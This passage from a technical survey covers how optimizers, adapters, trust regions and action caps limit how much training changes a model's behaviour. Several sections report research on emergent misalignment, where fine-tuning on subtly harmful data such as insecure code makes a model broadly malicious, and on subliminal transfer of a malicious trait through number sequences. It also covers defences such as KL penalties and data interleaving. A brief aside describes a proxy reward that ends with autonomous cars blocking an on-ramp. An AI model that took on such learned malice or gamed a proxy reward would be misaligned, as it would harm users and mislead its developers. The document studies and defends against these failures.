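Multiplying by $F^{-1}$ makes the step longer in directions that hardly affect the output. Of the two coins from earlier, one is fair and the other lands heads once in a thousand tosses. If the score rises equally fast with either coin's log-odds, the natural gradient moves the biased coin's log-odds about 250 times as far as the fair coin's.

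The approximation can also fail for long steps in insensitive directions. If the fair coin's log-odds rise by 0.02, the biased coin's rise by 5, which takes its chance of heads from 0.1% to 13%. The formula predicts a KL of about 0.0125 nats, but the actual $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is 0.13, because the direction was insensitive only near the starting point. Methods that use the natural gradient therefore need very small steps or a check on the actual KL.

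Muon, an optimizer for large networks, controls the spectral norm of each update instead. This norm is the largest of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions. Muon keeps the principal directions of the proposed update to a weight matrix but makes all the singular values roughly equal. The layer's output then changes by at most the update's spectral norm times the input's length.

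The spectral norm of a weight change, which is its largest singular value, is a much better guide to the effect on a layer's behaviour than the Euclidean length of its entries. If a 1,000 by 1,000 change has singular values that are all 0.01, its Euclidean length is 0.32, but it moves the layer's output by only 1% of the input's length. A change with the same Euclidean length but only one nonzero singular value can move the output by as much as 32% of the input's length.

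The bound covers only one layer and one step, and Muon is designed to speed up training rather than preserve behaviour. In the ParityMNIST experiment, the spectral norm of the total weight change predicted forgetting no better than the Fisher-weighted length did.

### How few weights need to change

Another way to limit the optimizer is to freeze most of the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices to some of the weight matrices. In the smallest version, rank 1, the added matrix is $ba^{\top}$ for two vectors $a$ and $b$. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, training adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

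A rank-one adapter has few parameters, but it can still change a model's behaviour broadly. It adds $b\,(a^{\top}x)$ to the layer's output, where $b$ is a fixed vector and $a^{\top}x$ is a single number calculated from the layer's input $x$. If that number is large for nearly every input, the adapter pushes the activations in the same direction whatever the user asks.

In emergent misalignment, for instance, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. It may suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that reliably caused this with rank-1 adapters in only a few layers, in models as small as half a billion parameters.

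### Four defences against emergent misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues looked for defences that a company could use when it lets customers fine-tune its models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with rank-32 adapters on four sets of subtly harmful answers, covering code, law, medicine and security. They then asked it 24 open-ended questions on other topics, and another language model judged the replies. They compared these defences:

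- A KL penalty on the model's outputs, measured on the same training data.
- LDIFS, a penalty on the squared distance between the old and new activations at every fifth layer.
- SafeLoRA, which works on the weights after training. It takes the difference between the chat model's weights and those of the raw model it came from. If an adapter matrix points too far away from the directions of that difference, SafeLoRA replaces it with its approximate projection onto them.
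- Interleaving, which mixes in ordinary harmless conversations equal to 5% of the training data.

A good defence should stop the bad behaviour from spreading while still letting the model learn what the customer's data teaches. The researchers therefore also counted harmful answers on the trained topics, where a high number shows that learning succeeded. They also tested learning on three harmless arithmetic tasks that changed the meanings of operators, so that "4 + 2" might equal 8. The table averages their results over the four harmful data sets and the three arithmetic tasks.

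| Defence | Misaligned answers, other topics | Misaligned answers, trained topics | Incoherent answers, other topics | Correct on changed arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% |
| Output KL | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Activation distance (LDIFS) | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% | 34.0% |
| Weight projection (SafeLoRA) | 10.8% | 20.5% | 3.3% | 31.8% |
| Interleaving | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% | 34.4% |

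On average, the KL penalty reduced misalignment on other topics by 91.5%, and interleaving reduced it by 87.1%. The reductions were similar for a model with 32 billion parameters, at 92.9% and 90.4%. SafeLoRA helped less, and its reductions ranged from 22% after training on law to 70% after training on medicine.

The KL penalty seems to have done more than weaken the training, although it also roughly halved learning on the trained topics. On the code data, a penalty a tenth as strong still reduced misaligned answers on other topics from 4.0% to 1.1%. It left learning on the trained topic intact, with 52.5% harmful answers compared with 51.6% without a penalty.

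LDIFS had almost no effect on anything, including learning on the trained topics. Its penalty was the strongest that Kaczér and colleagues tried, but it may have been too weak. On the changed arithmetic, they used a penalty ten times weaker. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether a stronger limit on activations would work.

The KL penalty's main drawback appeared on the arithmetic tasks with changed operators, where the model scored the same as it had before training. The penalty discourages any departure from the original model's answers, including harmless ones that the task requires. On questions in Faroese, however, the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it, up from zero before fine-tuning. The answers to these questions appear in a given passage, so fine-tuning may mostly have taught the expected format, which requires much less drift than learning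 new rules of arithmetic.

The protection a KL penalty provides may also be short-lived. Kaczér and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained with a KL penalty learned the narrow bad behaviour without becoming broadly misaligned. The model did become broadly misaligned after a little more training without the penalty.

### Limiting drift in a single trait

If developers know which trait worries them, they can limit drift in that trait alone. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to be malicious or to love owls, had it write number sequences, and removed any visible traces of the instruction. They then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the numbers. The student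 often acquired the teacher's trait.

Liu and colleagues measured the trait with a fixed set of questions, each with some answers that express the trait and some that don't. Suppose the original model gives a malicious answer an average log-probability of −4 per token and a safe answer −1, a difference of −3. If fine-tuning changes these to −3 and −1.2, the difference becomes −1.8, so the model has drifted by 1.2 towards the trait. The full measure, $d$, is a weighted sum of such drifts. To choose the weights, they compared the original model's log-probabilities under instructions to have the trait with those under neutral instructions.

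During training, they added the penalty

$$\lambda\big[\max(0,\,d-\tau)^2+\max(0,\,-d-\tau)^2\big],$$

which is zero while $d$ stays between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. Although they call $d$ a position along a "trait direction", they calculate it from the model's output probabilities. The method is therefore an output limit on one trait, and training may change the rest of the model's behaviour freely.

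They compared it with a KL penalty on a student of a malicious teacher, using Qwen2.5-7B:

| Limit | Misaligned answers | Accuracy on the number sequences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| Trait drift | 6.5% | 99.9% |
| KL, strength 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| KL, strength 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| KL, strength 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |

The strongest KL penalty reduced misaligned answers to 3.6% but lowered accuracy by 12.3 points. The trait limit had 6.5% misaligned answers and lost no accuracy. Interpolating between the last two rows suggests that a KL penalty with the same 6.5% rate would lower accuracy by about 11 points. With only three training runs per method, the misalignment rates are uncertain by several points, but the difference in accuracy is clear.

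However, the number task is particularly unfavourable to a KL penalty. Accuracy is measured on the training sequences themselves, and the teacher's more or less arbitrary numbers are hard to predict, so a student with 99.9% accuracy must have largely memorized them. If the original model would write a sequence once in $10^{20}$ attempts, always reproducing it requires a $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ of 46 nats for that prompt. A KL penalty directly discourages such a large divergence, but many useful skills require much less.

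Tests on the owl preference raise doubts about how specific the trait limit is. Students named owls as their favourite in 15.4% of answers without a limit, and in 2.0% when Liu and colleagues limited the owl trait. Limiting a random direction at right angles to the trait had little effect (13.0%). But limiting a direction built from shuffled animal labels still reduced the preference to 2.6%. Perhaps holding the model's answers about animals steady in almost any respect is enough to suppress the preference.

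The trait limit also sometimes reduced accuracy. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 4.3 points for the five animal preferences tested. The limit requires developers to know in advance which trait to measure, whereas a KL penalty covers traits nobody has thought of.

Liu and colleagues also turned the trait measure into a limit on the weights. At each step, they calculated the gradient of $d$ with respect to the adapter's weights and used it to predict $d$ after the proposed update. If the prediction fell outside the permitted range, they made the smallest change to the update that would bring the prediction back into range. This reduced the owl preference on Qwen from 15.4% to 0.3%. It is a control limit, but it works because each correction depends on how the weights currently affect the outputs.

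Weight changes of similar length can shift a model's behaviour in opposite directions. In one comparison, two Llama students trained on number sequences, one from a Llama teacher and the other from a Qwen teacher. Both teachers favoured owls. Over the first 100 updates, the students' weights travelled similar total distances, 24.6 and 26.5, but the student with the Llama teacher shifted towards owls by 1.2, while the student with the Qwen teacher shifted away from them by 2.7.

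A limit on selected activations may also be easy to get around. Liu and colleagues cite BLOCK-EM, which restrains internal features known to cause emergent misalignment. It suppressed the bad behaviour in short training runs, but the behaviour later returned, apparently through other routes in the network. A fixed set of test questions could have a similar weakness, since training might change how the model behaves on questions outside the set.

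### Steering activations by a measured amount

Developers can also change activations directly, without training. Activation steering adds a fixed vector $v$, multiplied by a strength $\gamma$, to the activations at one layer each time the model produces a token. If $\gamma$ is too small, the output barely changes, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. People usually find a good value by trial and error.

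Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, instead chose $\gamma$ from a KL limit. They wanted to shorten the reasoning a model writes before its answer. For each of 50 questions, they recorded the activations at the end of a long and a short piece of reasoning, and they used the average difference as $v$. They then looked for the largest $\gamma$ that kept $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ for the next token below $\varepsilon=0.001$ nats.

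The calculation needs to know how strongly the vector affects the logits. Let $a$ be the length of the change in the logits per unit of $\gamma$ for a very small push, and let $L$ limit how quickly this rate can change as the push grows. The logits then move by at most $a\gamma+\frac12L\gamma^2$. Whatever the original probabilities are, the KL is at most a quarter of the squared length of the logit change, which gives

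$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\tfrac14\big(a\gamma+\tfrac12L\gamma^2\big)^2.$$

If $L$ is negligible, the largest safe strength is $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}/a$. Otherwise, Azizi and colleagues solve $x^3+x^2=4\varepsilon L^2/a^4$ for $x$ and set

$$\gamma=\Big(1-\frac{x}{4}\Big)\frac{a}{L}\,x,$$

or zero if this is negative. For $a=2$ and $L=1$, the result is about 0.031. This is close to a Lipschitz bound, but it covers one layer, one direction and a small range of strengths, so it can be much tighter than a bound for the whole network.

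On a Llama-based reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, steering shortened the reasoning on school mathematics problems by 67%, and accuracy rose by 0.2 points. On QwQ-32B, it shortened the reasoning on harder problems by 51%, and accuracy rose by 0.4 points.

These are large effects for such a strict limit. When the rule holds, the steering changes the odds between any two next tokens by at most about 9%. But small changes can add up. By the chain rule, a limit of 0.001 nats per token allows 0.6 nats over 600 tokens, which is enough to change the text considerably.

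The limit also doesn't hold at every token. Azizi and colleagues estimate $a$ and $L$ from 50 sets of activations, using the median for $a$ and the 95th percentile for $L$. In about half of these cases, the logits respond more strongly than the median used in the rule. Where $a$ is twice the median, the same $\gamma$ allows about four times the intended KL. Using the largest measured value instead of the median would be safer but would weaken the steering everywhere else.

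## What does a trust region in reinforcement learning bound?

A trust region is a set of policies close enough to the current one for an update to be reliable. In reinforcement learning, trust regions usually limit how far an update may move the policy's action probabilities rather than its weights.

Steps of the same size in weight space can change a policy slightly or ruin it. Suppose a robot draws its steering angle from a bell curve, and an update moves the centre of the curve by 0.1 degrees. If the standard deviation is 1 degree, the KL between the old and new curves is 0.005 nats, and the robot steers almost as before. If the standard deviation is 0.01 degrees, the KL is 50 nats, and the robot almost never picks an angle it would have picked before. These curves often narrow during training, so a step size that works early can be disastrous later. The damage is also hard to repair because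 the policy collects the data for its own next update, and a robot that falls over immediately collects little data about walking.

### From weights to action probabilities

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that has a current policy $\pi$ and a candidate $\pi^*$ that seems better. Switching completely is risky because the learner only has estimates of how good each action is. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, estimates that are wrong by at most 0.001 still allow the average reward to fall by almost 0.2. They therefore mix the two policies:

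$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a|s)+\alpha\,\pi^*(a|s).$$

No action's probability can change by more than $\alpha$, however much the weights change. If the candidate's actions are better on average in the states that the current policy visits, a small enough $\alpha$ guarantees an improvement. But the guaranteed steps are tiny. With the same rewards and discount factor, $\alpha$ is 0.00025 for a candidate with an average advantage of 0.1, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

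Mixtures of policies are awkward to use with neural networks. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee to any two policies by measuring the distance between their action probabilities. Their method, TRPO, maximizes an estimate of the reward while keeping the KL between the old and new action probabilities below a limit. They show that limiting the Euclidean length of the weight change instead gives the ordinary policy gradient, which TRPO was meant to improve on.

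TRPO places an output limit on the network, whose outputs are action probabilities. The same limit is also a control limit for an agent acting in an environment, because the agent sets its actions directly.

### Predicting what an update will do

The advantage $A_\pi(s,a)$ is how much more reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward, discounted by $\gamma$ per step. The performance-difference identity states that for any new policy $\pi'$,

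$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t A_\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

At each step, the new policy's action is better or worse than the old policy's usual behaviour in that state by some amount. The discounted sum of these amounts, averaged over runs of the new policy, is exactly the gain in reward.

The identity requires data from the new policy, and before an update the learner only has data from the old one. Trust-region methods therefore maximize a surrogate $L$, which uses the new policy's action probabilities but the old policy's states:

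$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\sum_a \pi'(a|s_t)\,A_\pi(s_t,a)\Big].$$

For example, suppose a doctor sees each patient twice and can prescribe one dose of medicine at each visit. One dose raises the patient's health score by 1, but two doses lower it by 10 in total. The old policy never prescribes, and the new one prescribes with probability $\alpha$ at each visit. Under the old policy, no patient has had a dose before the second visit, so a dose looks worth 1 point at either visit and the surrogate predicts a gain of $2\alpha$. The actual gain is $2\alpha-12\alpha^2$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.2 and the actual gain is 0.08. With $\alpha=0.5$, it predicts a gain of 1, but the score falls by 2.

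The error grows with the square of $\alpha$ because it takes two departures from the old policy to cause it. Schulman and colleagues' proof uses the same idea. The surrogate correctly counts the effect of the first departure, and only later ones can make it wrong. Their improvement bound is

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\ \ge\ L-\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D_{\max}^2.$$

$D_{\max}$ is the largest total variation between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, and $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in absolute value. $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter, which is 100 for $\gamma=0.99$. It is squared because two departures could interact at any pair of steps, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of steps. If the right-hand side is positive, the update is certain to raise the reward.

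The bound is too cautious to use as it stands. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $A_{\max}=1$, the coefficient of $D_{\max}^2$ is 39,600. The squared total variation is at most the KL, so a KL limit of 0.01 nats in every state gives a penalty of up to 396. The surrogate's predicted gain can't exceed about 14 at that distance. With the KL form of the penalty, the limit would have to be below about 0.000013 nats to guarantee any improvement.

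Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a hard limit, and the largest KL over all states with the average over states that the old policy visits. They set this limit to 0.01 nats, nearly 800 times the value in the example. *Constrained Policy Optimization* later proved a weaker guarantee for an average limit. It caps how much reward an update can lose, and the cap depends on the size of the trust region. (*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) also uses this guarantee for agents that must obey additional constraints.)

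With TRPO, simulated robots learned to swim, hop and walk, while the natural gradient with a fixed penalty coefficient failed to produce hopping or walking that moved forward. A limit on the largest KL was practical only for balancing a pole, where learning was somewhat slower than with a limit on the average KL. This suggests the average was a reasonable substitute there, but the pole's controller had only six parameters.

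### How PPO clips an update

TRPO has to solve a constrained optimization problem at every update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced a simpler method, PPO, which became the standard for training language models with reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and record each action and its probability.
2. Estimate each action's advantage, $A$.
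3. During training, compute the ratio $\rho$ of the action's new probability to its recorded one.
4. Maximize the average of $\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-c,1+c)\,A\big)$, where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearest end of it.
5. Take several passes over the same data, then collect new data with the updated policy.

With a clip width of $c=0.2$, each recorded action has the following effect on training:

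| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Raises the probability | Raises the probability | No effect |
| Negative | No effect | Lowers the probability | Lowers the probability |

Clipping greatly improved PPO's average score on seven simulated robot tasks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with a clip width of 0.2. Without clipping or a penalty, it averaged −0.39, mainly because one robot did far worse than random. With the best KL penalty, whose strength was adjusted during training, it averaged 0.74.

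But clipping doesn't limit how far the policy moves. It stops an action's own updates from pushing its probability further past the boundary, but updates for other actions change the same weights and can carry that probability well past it, and nothing then pulls it back. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) concludes that PPO neither strictly limits the ratio nor enforces a trust region. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) cites a proof that the KL between the old and new policies is unbounded during these repeated passes. When *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) measured the average KL between successive policies, TRPO kept precisely to its limit, whereas PPO's clipping is only an attempt to approximate one.

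Clipping also checks only the action the policy took. The total variation between the old and new probabilities is half the average of $|\rho-1|$ over actions drawn from the old policy, so PPO in effect estimates it from a single draw. A language model may choose among more than 150,000 tokens, but most long contexts occur only once in a batch. If the sampled token keeps its probability of 0.5 while a second token's probability falls by 0.4 and a third's rises by 0.4, $\rho$ is 1 but the total variation is 0.4.

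### Large ratios and large shifts

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that the ratio can be misleading even about the sampled token. They compare a rare token that becomes more common with a common token that becomes rarer. The table gives the effect of PPO's clipping and of their own method, DPPO, at its recommended threshold of 0.15, if the reward favours both changes.

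| Change in probability | Ratio | Probability moved | PPO, clip width 0.2 | DPPO, threshold 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | Stops the push | Lets it continue |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | Lets it continue | Stops the push |

PPO blocks the change that moves about 1% of the probability but allows the one that moves 19%. DPPO instead ignores a token when the update would push its probability further from the old value and the divergence between the old and new distributions already exceeds the threshold. It always allows updates that move the probability back toward the old value.

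Storing full distributions over the vocabulary takes too much memory, so DPPO approximates the divergence. The simpler version uses the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, and a fuller version also tracks the 20 most probable tokens. Both give a lower bound on the true divergence. The simpler version would miss the earlier case in which a probability of 0.4 moves between two other tokens. The two versions performed about equally well in Qi and colleagues' tests.

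Whether the rare token's change is small depends on what the limit is for. Total variation is the right measure for limiting changes in the expected value of a bounded reward, because moving 1% of the probability can't change that value much. But the token's probability has risen a hundredfold. DPPO's threshold would allow a token that begins a harmful answer to go from one in 10,000 to 15% in a single update. PPO's ratio test is crude, but it resists this kind of change.

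### Why language-model training collapses

In language-model training, trust regions also have to deal with mismatched probabilities between two programs. Usually, a fast program generates the text and another computes the gradients. Even with identical weights, the two can assign different probabilities to a token because they round numbers differently. The gap can be large in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks. Li and colleagues describe how a tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks are used and shift a token's probability from 0.9 to about 0.001. Limiting weight changes wouldn't prevent this, because it can happen when the weights haven't changed at all.

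PPO's clipping can make the problem worse. If a token had probability 0.001 when the model wrote it, but the training program computes its probability as 0.9, the ratio is 900. When the advantage is negative, PPO leaves this ratio unclipped, so the token counts 900 times as much as it would at a ratio of 1.

Qi and colleagues studied the resulting collapses by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Without a trust region, the gap between the two programs grew and performance collapsed, even with very small learning steps. DPPO stayed stable and came close to 100%. A version that measured divergence from the training program's recomputed probabilities, instead of the probabilities that had produced the text, also collapsed.

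At most 0.5% of updates caused most of the instability. Training became stable when the researchers blocked only the updates that penalized a token after its probability had fallen by at least 0.5. When they raised the cut-off to 0.8, training collapsed again. An average over all tokens could easily look harmless while these few updates destabilized training.

In larger tests on models with up to 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned competition mathematics faster and reached higher scores than two ratio-based methods, which often became unstable. It also raised the score of a learned reward model faster than ratio clipping did. A higher reward score alone doesn't show that the answers were better, but one of the resulting models also had a length-adjusted win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test of answer quality.

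### Projection, smoother penalties and tighter early limits

Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, replace clipping with a KL limit on each token's whole distribution. If the new distribution $\pi'$ is too far from the old distribution $\pi$, TROLL finds the closest one that meets the limit, which is proportional to

$$\pi(a|s)^{1-w}\,\pi'(a|s)^{w}.$$

The weight $w$ is 1 if the new distribution is within the limit and gets smaller the further the distribution is outside it. Five to ten tokens usually hold more than 99.99% of the probability, so TROLL can ignore nearly all the others. TROLL beat clipping by about 3 to 10 percentage points in mathematics and 7 to 18 in programming.

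The projected distribution meets the limit exactly, but only the training objective uses it. The model still produces the unprojected distribution, which can be arbitrarily far from the old one. Becker and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the model towards the projection, so the limit on the model's actual behaviour is soft.

DPPO has the same weakness as PPO in that it stops pushing a token outward but doesn't pull it back. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) had already replaced PPO's clipping with a smooth penalty on the ratio. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, do the same for DPPO. In their method, DRPO, an outward push on a token whose probability has changed by $D$ is multiplied by

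$$1-\frac{D}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the threshold. The push has half its strength at half the threshold, disappears at the threshold and reverses beyond it. Across six settings, DRPO matched or beat the best of the other methods. Training without any trust region sometimes did well too, but its accuracy dropped in three of the settings, in one case from 25% to 17%.

The explanation for DRPO's success is less certain. Yao and colleagues attribute it to the pull back from outside the boundary, and a version that applied the penalty only outside DPPO's region did about as well. But they give the threshold in their experiments as 12.5. If this is $\delta$, the pull never occurs, because a probability can't change by more than 1. The penalty would then alter each push by at most 8%. The figure may instead be the penalty's coefficient, $1/(2\delta)$, which would make $\delta$ equal to 0.04.

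Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, vary the divergence limit by token position because an early token influences everything that follows. In a text of 4,096 tokens, a change at the first position affects 4,095 later ones, about 43 times as many as a change at the 4,000th. Their method, CPPO, sets tighter limits near the start and caps the weighted average divergence of the text so far, so a text that has already drifted has less room to drift further. With the same limit on individual tokens, halving this cap halves the worst-case error in the surrogate. Mao and colleagues report that CPPO achieved the best average scores on three years of a mathematics competition at every model size they tried.

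### Errors grow with length

The doctor's two visits left room for only one harmful combination, but a long text has millions of pairs of tokens. For rewards between 0 and 1, the classical bound on the surrogate's error is

$$T(T-1)\,\delta,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\delta$ is now the largest KL at any token. The bound adds up an error for each position. That error depends on how far the preceding text may have shifted, and the classical argument lets the shift grow in proportion to the position. With 4,096 tokens and 0.0001 nats per token, the bound is 1,677, for a reward that can never exceed 1.

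Li and colleagues derive tighter bounds for the same length and the same KL per token:

| What the bound uses | Growth with length | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Classical argument | $T^2$ | 1,677 |
| Pinsker's inequality for the preceding text | $T^{3/2}$ | 35.0 |
| KL between whole texts of at most 0.01 | $T$ | 8.2 |
| Total variation of at most 0.005 per token and 0.05 between whole texts | $T$ | 4.1 |

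The last two rows need additional assumptions. By the chain rule, a limit of 0.0001 nats per token allows a KL of up to 0.41 nats between whole texts, so a KL of 0.01 requires most tokens to be well below the limit.

Even the best bound is too weak to be useful at these settings. It guarantees an improvement only if the surrogate predicts a gain of more than 4.1, but the real gain can't exceed 1. The KL per token would have to be about 35 times smaller for the bound in the second row to reach 1. The assumptions behind the last row directly give a much tighter limit on the change in reward. If the total variation between whole texts is at most 0.05, the expected reward can't rise or fall by more than 0.05. The bound on the surrogate's error is still too loose to show whether the reward rose or fell.

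Li and colleagues propose Trust Region Masking, which enforces a limit on every token by discarding a whole text from training if the KL at any token exceeds the threshold. Ignoring only that token wouldn't be enough, because the later text still depends on it. In tests on a model with 8 billion parameters, PPO's clipping made training less stable than using unclipped ratios, while masking kept it stable. A loose limit on either the largest KL or the average KL failed alone, but the two together worked.

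The experiments used a threshold of 0.05 nats for the largest KL, 500 times the value in the calculation, so the success of masking doesn't confirm that the bounds are useful. Masking also can't establish the bounds' main condition, a small KL in every context that the model can reach, because discarding a text changes the training data but not the two models that assign it different probabilities. Li and colleagues point out that if the condition held, masking would have nothing to discard. They recommend watching the share of texts that pass, since a low share shows that the condition has failed.

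Masking also favours short answers. If each token has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, the method discards about 10% of 1,000-token answers and 63% of 10,000-token answers. Li and colleagues offer variants that correct for length.

### A small average can hide a large change

TRPO limits the average KL rather than the largest, so it allows the case in Li and colleagues' earlier proof, where two models differ sharply in one rare context but hardly at all on average. Sampling will probably miss such a context. If it occurs once in a million texts, a batch of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including it.

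An average limit still protects the expected reward on the prompts it covers. For language models, Qi and colleagues prove that the surrogate's error is at most $4R_{\max}$ times the expected sum of the tokens' total variations, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. A context that hardly ever occurs contributes almost nothing to this sum or to the expected reward. The average is therefore enough to check whether an update helps overall, but not to rule out a rare and serious failure.

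### One update or a whole training run

People use the term "trust region" for limits that could bound three different things:

| Quantity | Measured from | What a small value guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the training objective | The actual gain from the update | The predicted gain is close to the real one |
| Drift per update | The policy that produced the latest data | One update changes the action probabilities only slightly |
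| Total drift | The base policy | The final action probabilities are close to the trusted ones |

The improvement bound concerns the error in the training objective, whichever reward the optimizer uses. If that reward is a proxy, the bound guarantees steady improvement only on the proxy. In the traffic example, a perfect trust region could make average speed rise at every update until the autonomous cars had blocked the on-ramp.

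TRPO, DPPO and TROLL all measure drift from a recent policy, and this reference policy changes with every update. KL grows with the square of the distance, so 100 updates of 0.01 nats in the same direction can take the steering robot 100 nats from its original policy, even though each update stays within the limit.

The choice of distance determines how quickly a rare action can become common. A token with a probability of 0.0001 could reach 0.9 in six updates if each update could add at most 0.15 to its probability, but it would need 50 if each could multiply the probability by at most 1.2. PPO and DPPO don't strictly enforce these limits, so the probability could rise in fewer updates.

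Smaller steps slow the policy's movement but don't limit where it ends up. In a two-state example from Kakade and Langford, the learner follows the ordinary policy gradient in infinitely small steps. The policy initially spends 20% of its time in one of the states. As it learns to stay in the other, that share falls as low as one in ten million, and learning stalls because the policy almost never visits the state where it still needs to improve.

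Limiting total drift requires a fixed reference. Becker and colleagues state that TROLL has none, whereas training from human feedback often adds a KL penalty for diverging from the original model. A developer can use both a moving reference, to keep each update reliable, and a fixed one, to discourage the updates from adding up to too large a change.

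## Do small changes in actions keep the consequences small?

Some limits cap the size of each action, such as how far a robot may turn a wheel. Others, such as trust regions, keep the probabilities of actions close to those of another policy. Both can fail to keep the consequences small when the environment amplifies small changes or lets them build up. An agent may take thousands of actions in a row, each starting from the state the last one left.

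### Capping the size of each action

Take an environment whose state is a single number $x$, such as how far a drone is tilting. At each step $t$, the agent adds a push $u_t$ of at most 0.01 in either direction:

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t,\qquad |u_t|\le 0.01.$$

If the drone starts level and the agent always pushes as hard as it can in the same direction, the state after $n$ steps is $0.01\,(a^n-1)/(a-1)$, or $0.01\,n$ if $a=1$.

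| Environment | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=0.8$ | 0.045 | just under 0.05 | just under 0.05 |
| $a=1$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $a=1.2$ | 0.26 | 455 | 4.1 million |

The cap is the same in every row, so the results differ only because of the environment. With $a=0.8$, each push fades and the state never reaches 0.05. With $a=1.2$, each push grows by 20% per step, and the first push accounts for a sixth of the final displacement.

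*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a general condition for the damped case. After $k$ steps, the effect of a push on the state must be at most $C\rho^k$ times the size of the push, with $\rho<1$. A cap on actions then limits the total effect of all the pushes to $C/(1-\rho)$ times the cap, however long the agent runs. When $a=0.8$, the condition holds with $C=1$ and $\rho=0.8$, so the factor is 5 and the bound is 0.05.

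### Why engineers also limit the state

In an unstable environment, a cap on actions can make things worse, because it also limits corrections. With $a=1.2$, a state above 0.05 grows by more than 0.01 per step on its own, so no permitted action can bring it back. Four actions in the wrong direction are enough to push it past 0.05. Halving the cap would halve both the size of bad pushes and the range of states from which the agent can recover.

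In general, capping a controller's inputs does not guarantee that the system's state stays bounded. *Global stabilization of linear systems with bounds on the feedback* (2016) explains that a controller with capped inputs can stabilize a linear system from every starting state only if no part of the system grows exponentially by itself. *Input-constrained funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2022) shows that in some nonlinear systems, if the cap is too small, the state goes to infinity in finite time whatever the controller does. *Respect the unstable* (Stein, 2003) warns about systems that combine instability with capped inputs, and notes that inadequate control systems in such cases have led to deaths.

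Control engineers therefore also constrain the state, such as an aircraft's angle or a reactor's temperature. But a rule against bad states isn't enough by itself. Suppose $x$ must stay between −1 and 1. A state of 0.5 obeys this rule, but with $a=1.2$ it will pass 1 within five steps even if the agent pushes back as hard as it can. As *Input Redundancy under Input and State Constraints* (2023) explains, the state has to stay inside the largest set in which permitted inputs can hold it. Here that set runs from −0.05 to 0.05, a twentieth of the range the rule allows.

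Finding this set requires a model of the environment, and the two kinds of limit must be compatible. *Low-Complexity Control Under Input Saturation and Performance Constraints* (2026) describes a controller designed for both. The stability proof holds only if the controller's settings satisfy certain inequalities.

### When actions react to the state

A damped environment can become unstable once a policy reacts to it. Suppose $a=0.8$ and the base policy never pushes, so the state stays at zero. A new policy pushes by $0.4x$. Both policies do the same thing at $x=0$, so comparing them only in the state that the base policy visits would show no difference. But the new policy turns the system into $x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t$, and a disturbance of 0.001 grows to about 9 in 50 steps.

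A hard cap of 0.01 on every push would have kept the consequences small, because the environment is damped. Keeping the average difference from the base policy small, over the states the base policy visits, doesn't have the same effect.

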